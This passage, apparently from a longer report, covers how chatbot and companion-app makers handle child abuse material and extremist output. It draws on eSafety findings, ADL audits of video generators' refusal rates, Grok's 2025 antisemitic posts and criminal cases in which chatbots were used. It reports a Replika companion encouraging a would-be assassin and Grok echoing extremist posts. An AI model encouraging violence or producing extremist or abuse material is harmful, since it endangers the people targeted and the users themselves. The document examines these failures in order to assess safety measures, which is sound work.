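eSafety found that Nomi and Chub AI did not red-team all the models they used, so they could not know how some of them would respond to a determined user. Neither Chai nor Nomi said that it reported child abuse material to the police or NCMEC. When users repeatedly tried to generate such material, Nomi suspended their accounts for seven days, which eSafety considered inadequate. Character.AI, the largest of the four, told NCMEC about known abuse material in prompts but not about new material.

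The number of user reports about child abuse material that each company confirmed between July and September 2025 seems to tell a different story:

| App | Confirmed reports | Australian children aged 10 to 17 who had used it |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 1,527 | 5% |
| Chub AI | 47 | 0.4% |
| Chai | 8 | 1% |
| Nomi | 2 | 0.3% |

Character.AI had the most confirmed reports and also the most complete checks. Its greater popularity may explain some of the difference, although the reports are worldwide and the survey covers only Australian children. It also had staff to review complaints. Nomi and Chub AI had no dedicated safety staff, yet Nomi would look the safest of the four apps if they were ranked by confirmed reports. All 47 of Chub AI's reports concerned drawings and came from trusted flaggers, outside experts whose reports a service takes especially seriously.

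The regulator's questions had some effect. According to eSafety, Chub AI withdrew from Australia, Character.AI introduced age checks there and removed chat from its version for under-18s, and Chai ended free access to its companions. Nomi promised better age checks and said it had improved its detection of abuse material. Most of these changes keep children away from the apps but don't stop adults from using them to make abuse material.

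### Audits of extremist output

Terrorist content has no equivalent of NCMEC's totals because US law doesn't require companies to report it. X has begun sending Ofcom quarterly reports on how it handles user complaints about suspected hate and terror posts. The first showed faster reviews, but Ofcom still had doubts about how effectively X removes illegal content, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*. The reports cover posts on X, whether written by a person or an AI, so they can't show how often Grok produces extremist material.

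Outsiders can fill part of this gap by prompting the products directly, as Tech Against Terrorism did for its benchmark. In 2025, the Anti-Defamation League, a US group that monitors antisemitism and extremism, gave 50 hateful or extremist prompts to four video generators, including Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2. Each produced videos for at least 40% of the prompts. Sora 2 refused the most, at 60%.

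These figures are not comparable with Tech Against Terrorism's, which counted only help that an attacker could use. Fifty prompts is also a small sample, so a refusal rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

Grok also failed in this category in July 2025, when it posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler on X. xAI apologised and blamed a change to the code behind the @Grok account, which was live for about 16 hours and made the bot echo users' extremist posts. The bot failed without a skilled attacker, and checking ordinary conversations after the change could have revealed the problem.

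### Documented use by extremists

Extremists have most clearly used generative AI for propaganda. In 2023 Tech Against Terrorism reported an archive of more than 5,000 AI-generated items from terrorist and violent extremist channels. In 2024 supporters of Islamic State circulated news bulletins with AI-generated presenters. These cases show that extremists found the tools useful, but not that the propaganda won more recruits than propaganda made with older methods would have.

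A few violent cases involve chatbots more directly:

- A man who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, intending to kill the Queen, had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion on the app Replika. The court heard that it had encouraged him.
- Las Vegas police said that a soldier who blew up a vehicle outside a hotel in January 2025 had used ChatGPT in his planning. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given publicly available information and warned against harmful acts. The FBI described the case as a suicide, so it may not count as terrorism.
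- US investigators said that the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025 had used an AI chat program to research explosives. The FBI called that attack terrorism.

The attacker in each of these cases might have succeeded without the chatbot. The cases came to light only because the police searched the devices of people who had already acted. Nobody knows how many others asked similar questions, or how many gave up after a refusal.

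The evidence that people use AI to cause harm is much stronger for CSAM than for terrorism. Analysts have confirmed thousands of illegal files and investigators have identified hundreds of victims, while the evidence for terrorism consists of collections of propaganda and a handful of criminal cases. Evidence about particular products is better for terrorist content, because auditors can publish a failure rate for a named model. For CSAM, outsiders got close to such a rate for Grok only because it had already posted the images publicly.
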